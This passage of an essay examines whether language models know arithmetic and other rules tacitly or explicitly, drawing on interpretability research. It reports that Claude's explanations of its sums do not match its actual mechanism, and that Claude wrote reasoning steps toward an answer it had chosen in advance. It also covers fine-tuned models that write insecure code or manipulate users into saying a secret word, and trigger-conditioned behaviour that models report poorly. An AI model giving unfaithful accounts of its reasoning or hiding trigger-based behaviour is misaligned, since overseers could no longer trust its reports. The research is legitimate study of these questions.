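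### Mechanisms that work for any content

Some networks do learn mechanisms that apply in the same way to different contents. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 experiment in which Y. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on short programs that assign values to variables. To find the value of c in "a = 7, b = a, c = b", for instance, the network would have to follow the chain back to 7. It first relied on shallow heuristics but eventually developed a general mechanism. Interventions showed that its attention heads passed information along the chain regardless of the particular names or values.

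This is a much better candidate for tacit knowledge of a general rule than a separate heuristic for each variable would be. It comes from a network trained for the purpose, but in 2023 Feng and Steinhardt found something related in ordinary language models, which can connect a thing with its attribute by adding a matching abstract label to both. In a text about Ann in Paris and Bob in Rome, one label could link Ann to Paris and another could link Bob to Rome. The same method would work for other people and cities.

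Other influences may still outweigh a general mechanism. G. Kim and colleagues (2025) found a circuit in language models that assesses arguments by their logical form, but the models' knowledge of the world can override it. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of a model that is less likely to accept a valid argument concluding that some apples are institutions than one concluding that all apples are fruits. They also cite Rai and colleagues (2025), who studied how language models balance brackets and found that strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from around zero to nearly 100%.

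A network may also have several mechanisms that can each do the same task alone. According to Queloz and Beckmann, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small circuit that could do a task by itself, discouraging each search from reusing connections found in earlier ones. They found several circuits with little overlap. This complicates Davies's requirement of a causal common factor. If two circuits both contribute in every case, the network has two common factors, and disabling one may have little effect. If different circuits handle different cases, the network may have no common factor, even though it always gives the right answer.

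### Four possible verdicts

On a strict reading of Davies's account, a network that uses different heuristics for different sums has no tacit knowledge of the general rule, but the same standard may also credit it with knowing many narrower rules. For example, if one node helps to produce every answer between 150 and 180, that node is a common factor for that range. Crediting the network with narrower rules is informative only if the rules are far fewer than the cases they cover, because any table of answers can be rewritten as a list of rules about single sums.

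A third verdict is that the network has approximate knowledge, which matches Davies's view that claims of tacit knowledge about distributed networks are at best approximately correct. This can mean that a mechanism follows the rule exactly in most cases, or that it comes close in every case, as with Claude's estimate of 92 for 36 + 59. An engineer needs to know which is meant, because the first calls for a list of exceptions and the second calls for another mechanism to correct the small errors.

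Queloz and Beckmann favour a fourth verdict, that understanding comes in degrees of depth and hold. Depth depends on how accurate and general the network's mechanism is, while hold depends on how reliably the network applies that mechanism correctly and uses it to determine the output.

Suppose two networks each get 90% of sums right. The first has a mechanism that works for every sum, but other parts of the network override it in a tenth of cases. The second has a mechanism that works for only nine-tenths of sums. The first network's knowledge is deeper but has a weaker hold on its answers. Strengthening its mechanism might correct its errors, as with the brackets, whereas the second would need to learn something new. A single score for how much each network knows would hide this difference. Queloz and Beckmann do not offer a scale for either dimension, so anyone who claims that a network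 "partly knows" a rule should state which cases its mechanism covers and how often it controls the answer.

### The verdicts on Llama-3.1-8B

In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 98.0% of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. That is enough for an instrumental ascription within this range but not beyond it, because the accuracy of the models that Barman and colleagues tested collapsed on longer sums.

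The evidence does not support saying that the network knows the rule for carrying. The circles can give the digits of a sum without a component that passes an extra ten from one column to the next, and none of these analyses found such a component. There is good evidence for narrower rules, including those implemented by the clusters that compute sums on circles with different periods. The detailed classification of heuristics comes from an analysis of the closely related Llama-3-8B.

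For addition itself, the evidence best supports approximate knowledge. The same 28 nodes contribute to ordinary sums and to questions about months, weekdays and hours, as one would expect if these tasks shared a mechanism. But Feucht and colleagues did not show that these nodes are responsible for the answer in every sum, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for the sum had less causal influence in this model than in the other two.

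Judging by degree shows something the other verdicts miss, which is that the mechanism is fairly deep, since it works for several kinds of question, but the model does not always use its result well. The model got only 82% of month questions right when the number of months to add was at most 12. Among the month questions it answered wrongly, including some with larger numbers such as "twenty months after October", patching still recovered the correct sum 63% of the time. For that question, the model could add 20 to 10 to get 30 and then fail to convert 30 to June, in which case more practice at addition would not be the obvious remedy.

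This verdict may not apply to the much stronger models of 2026. Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024, and the experiments made it answer without writing out intermediate steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that models of other sizes may learn different algorithms, and that models which receive numbers one digit at a time need extra steps to combine the digits.

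## Judging networks that can state the rule

The networks that philosophers argued about around 1990 could not explain themselves. A language model can. If someone asks it how to add two-digit numbers, it will describe the school method, including the carrying. It is tempting to conclude that the model has explicit knowledge of the rule, but that could mean several things:

- The model can state the rule when asked.
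- The model stores a representation of the rule, such as a memorised sentence from a textbook.
- The model reads the rule as text while it works, for example in its prompt.

None of these is enough for explicit knowledge. As Budding explains, the representation must also help cause the answer. A model could state the school method perfectly without ever using it to add, or have the method in its prompt and not use it. So we have to find out whether the statement affects the answers.

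### Claude's account of 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of a sum with the mechanism that produced the answer. The Anthropic researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of about 92 with a final digit of 5.

To trace how the model reached its answer, the researchers trained a substitute for its blocks of nodes. The substitute has 30 million features and is easier to interpret. One feature responds to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and it activates another for sums near 92. On a separate pathway, a feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it activates features for sums ending in 5. They compare this pathway to the table of single-digit sums that many people memorise.

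They then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers also traced how Claude produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the different prompt had not made it switch to carrying.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to add by a separate process that adjusts its weights until the answers are right. People usually explain addition by describing carrying, so Claude does too. It would probably give the same explanation whatever mechanism it used, which makes the explanation weak evidence about the mechanism.

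Claude's reply was partly right. Something in the model combines the 6 and the 9, and this determines the last digit. But the researchers found no equivalent of the carried 1 in the pathways they traced. Checking each step of an explanation is therefore more informative than asking whether the whole explanation is true.

Claude also left out a rule that it does use. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is active in many texts that contain no explicit sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude has to predict the year. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

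The evidence that Claude does not carry is less complete. The researchers say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so a carry signal could be in the part they did not trace. They traced how Claude produced the answer but not how it produced the explanation, so their account of why the two differ remains a hypothesis.

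### Rules that models learn from examples and put into words

A model's statement of a rule is better evidence when the model could not have copied it from its training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to predict the outputs of 19 simple functions, such as x + 14. Each function had a meaningless name of six random letters, and the training data never described it. When asked, the models could correctly define most of the simple functions, but they had trouble with more complicated ones that combine multiplication and addition. In a separate test, they did well even with unusual constants, as in x + 883.

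In another experiment, ten models learned the distances and directions between well-known cities and five places with names such as "City 50337", which stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. When asked which city a number stood for, the models were right 56% of the time on average. In a third experiment, the models saw only whether sums of hidden variables, each either 0 or 1, were odd or even. They gave the correct value of a variable an average probability of 80%.

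Treutlein and colleagues tested whether the models were remembering individual examples and working out the rule only when asked. They put up to 200 examples in the prompt of a model that had not trained on them. This model did worse than the trained models on every task and essentially failed with the cities and hidden variables. They concluded that the trained models had probably learned the hidden facts during training. But the trained models' ability to state what they had learned was unreliable. When the training data mixed two functions without naming either, the models identified the pair only slightly more often than the baseline, even though they had learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly.

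In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models can also describe tendencies they have learned from examples. They fine-tuned existing models, or trained them further, on examples of a behaviour without any description of it. A model trained to write insecure code could then state, "The code I write is insecure", according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments with Gemma and Qwen models, including a game in which the model tries to make the user say a secret word.

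| What the model learned to do | Answers that showed awareness of it |
|---|---|
| Choose risky options | 100% |
| Write insecure code | 85% |
| Make the user say "ring" | 66% |
| Make the user say "spring" | 56% |

Some of the questions offered only two options, such as "secure or insecure", so these figures include some lucky guesses.

### One cause for the behaviour and the statement

Training a model to make risky choices can change how it describes itself, though the reason is not obvious. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of fine-tuning often has much the same effect as adding one fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's activations. In a model that had learned to choose safe options, the vector was associated with words such as "cautious" and "lowering", in several languages.

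They hypothesise that the model already had a representation of caution, which it used for many purposes, and that the vector strengthens this representation, changing both the choices and the self-descriptions. Bozoukov and colleagues likewise reproduced nearly all the self-descriptions in their experiments with a single vector for each behaviour. Each vector was specific to its behaviour. The ones for risky choices led to descriptions of insecure code in only about a fifth of answers.

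If the hypothesis is right, the vector is a good candidate for the causal common factor that Davies requires, and the model's self-description is another of its effects. The model does not use the sentence "I take risks" to choose risky options, so its knowledge is tacit even though it can state the rule.

This kind of tacit knowledge differs from the kind Evans described, which a speaker uses only to speak and understand. The models could use what they had learned for tasks that were not in the training data. Those that had learned about City 50337 could answer questions about its food, giving the right dish an average probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries, and those that had learned functions could invert them.

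Self-description works less well for conditional behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained models to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. The models did so almost perfectly on new examples, but they were worse than the original model at reporting that they had a trigger. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) also describes self-reports as less reliable when a behaviour depends on a trigger. This may be because a model already has a concept of risk-taking but not of taking risks after a particular phrase. Many rules that researchers care about are conditional, including the rule for when to carry.

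### Training models to explain themselves

Researchers have tried to make self-reports more reliable by training models to give them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 characters who each had to make one type of choice. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between two condos. Each character had a random value from −100 to 100 for the importance of each of five attributes, such as ceiling height, and chose the option with the higher value of

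v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + v₃x₃ + v₄x₄ + v₅x₅,

where v is the importance of an attribute and x is how much of it the option has. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 50 choices by each character, without revealing the importance values. They then estimated the values that best explained the model's own choices for these characters, and separately asked the model to report them.

The reported and estimated values correlated at 0.54, compared with 0.10 for the original model. After the researchers trained the model to report the values for half of the characters, the correlation for the other half was 0.74. The share of variation explained therefore rose from about 29% to 55%. The training also improved the model's reports about preferences that the researchers had not given it.

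Plunkett and colleagues call these accurate reports of internal processes, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They estimated the importance values by fitting a formula to the model's choices, so the values are an instrumental description. The model's reports could match these values even if nothing inside it multiplied ceiling height by a number.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, came closer to testing knowledge of a mechanism. They trained a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B to predict how the original's answer would change after an intervention, which was patching the original's activations in one task and removing a hint such as "Hint: B" from a multiple-choice question in the other.

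| Model making the prediction | Correct about patching | Correct about removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The trained copy did better than Llama, which suggests it had some access to Qwen's workings that another model lacked. But Llama's score for patching shows how much a model can learn about another from examples. *Looking Inward* (2024) also reports that a model trained to predict its own behaviour does so better than another model trained on the same data, and adapts its predictions when that behaviour changes. Plunkett and colleagues object that a model could do this by computing its answer internally and then describing it. A person can predict their answer to 36 + 59 by working it out, without learning anything about how they add.

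Training can also bring out information that a model does not report when asked. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned many copies of a model to have different known behaviours. They then trained one small set of additional weights, the adapter, to make each copy describe its own behaviour. With the adapter, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights correctly described 77.3% of behaviours that were not in the adapter's training data, compared with under 10% without it. So a model's failure to state a rule when asked is only weak evidence that it has no information about the rule.

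A trained self-report is similar to a probe that produces sentences. Like a probe, it may reveal information that the model does not use when it acts. Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking such reports against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### Rules in a prompt or a chain of reasoning

When a rule is in a model's prompt, researchers can edit the text to see whether the model uses it. Suppose the prompt describes the school method but tells the model to carry 2 instead of 1. Following this instruction for 15 + 85 gives 110, so a model that answers 100 has ignored it. With the correct instructions, an answer of 100 would not show whether the model had used them, because a model that ignored them could still give that answer. Barman and colleagues' Qwen3 model did something similar when it got most five-digit sums right while recording incorrect steps.

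Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Millière and Buckner point out that when people write down a proof, each step is a key part of the input to the next. This need not be true of a model. They cite evidence that the validity of the written steps can correlate surprisingly little with whether the answer is right, and that models can even do better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a mathematical example in which Claude first selected the number the calculation should reach and then generated steps that led there.

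The written steps can still matter, because they let a model solve problems that take more successive steps than it can manage in one pass through its layers. To find out whether a particular step matters, a researcher can change it and let the model continue. If the model has written "carry 1" while adding 15 and 85, the researcher can replace the 1 with 0. A model that relies on the written carry should then answer 90.

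So the same model might carry when it writes out a sum in columns but not when it answers in one word. If it said "I carried the 1" both times, the statement would be true only of the first answer.

### An agent that keeps notes in English

Some AI systems combine a language model with files where they store information for later use. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, call these systems language agents and argue that they have beliefs and desires. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town. Each agent recorded its observations, plans and goals in English, and a language model generated the agent's next action from these notes. One agent's notes included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it invited all the other residents and asked what activities they would like.

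Fodor proposed in 1987 that beliefs and desires are states that have meanings which can be evaluated, for instance as true or false, that have causal powers, and that largely fit our everyday generalisations about how beliefs and desires lead to action. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the sentences in agents' files meet all three conditions, and conclude that "their language of thought is English!"

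The files do contain explicit representations. Someone can find a sentence about the party, read it and change it, much as the builders of Cyc could with its rules. A neural network still has to interpret the sentence and act on it, but that is not a decisive objection, because Fodor allowed rules to be unwritten as long as the symbols they work on are explicit and structured.

It is harder to tell whether the network responds to the structure of the sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn's machine, which infers "it is raining" from a conjunction, would work the same way on any two statements joined by "and". A language model turns the sentence into activations, and what it does next may depend on what the sentence is about, as with the valid argument that some apples are institutions. Even if an agent has a rule written in English in a file, it may not apply the rule the same way to every case.

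The sentence may also have no effect. Park and colleagues' agents used the language model to decide which memories were relevant, so an agent could overlook a note. An agent therefore has explicit knowledge of a rule only if it finds the note and applies it. This knowledge belongs to the whole agent, because the network itself does not store the note.

For example, a shop's agent might have the note "Take 10% off orders over $50." If someone changes 10% to 20%, the agent should charge $48 for a $60 order instead of $54. The tester should also try this with unfamiliar products and odd amounts. Finally, the tester should delete the note and check whether the agent still gives the discount, because the model may have learned from its training data that shops often give such discounts.

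Developers can also use written rules to train a model. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses in training Claude. "Claude's new constitution" says that Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, and that safety includes not undermining appropriate human oversight. A trained model can recite this principle or act on it without having the document in its prompt, and it might do one without the other. Testers would have to ask Claude about the principle and, separately, put it in situations where its aims conflict. Even if its words matched its actions, testers could not conclude from the training document that a single internal state produced both.

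### Four combinations of stating and using a rule

A system can state a rule without using it, and vice versa. Here, a system uses a rule if a text of the rule or an internal mechanism corresponding to it helps produce the system's behaviour.

| Combination | Example | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| States the rule and uses it | A shop's agent quotes its discount note and applies it | Change the note and see whether the prices change to match |
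| States the rule but does not use it | Claude describes carrying after adding 36 and 59 in one pass | Search for a carry signal and, if there is one, change it to see whether the answer shifts by ten |
| Uses the rule but does not state it | Claude combines final digits 6 and 9 to get 5, but does not mention this method | Swap the feature for another pair of digits, then ask about the method in several ways |
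| Neither states the rule nor uses it | A calculator looks up sums in a table instead of carrying | Change one entry and see whether only that sum changes |

Both of Claude's examples are provisional. A failed search for a carry signal is weaker evidence than a successful intervention, since researchers may have looked in the wrong place. And Claude might describe its method for final digits if asked differently, or after the kind of training Shenoy and colleagues used.

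The models that learned to choose risky options also state a rule and use it, but there is no note to edit. The corresponding test is to remove the steering vector and see whether both the choices and the self-descriptions revert. If only the self-descriptions change, the model's choices have some other cause.
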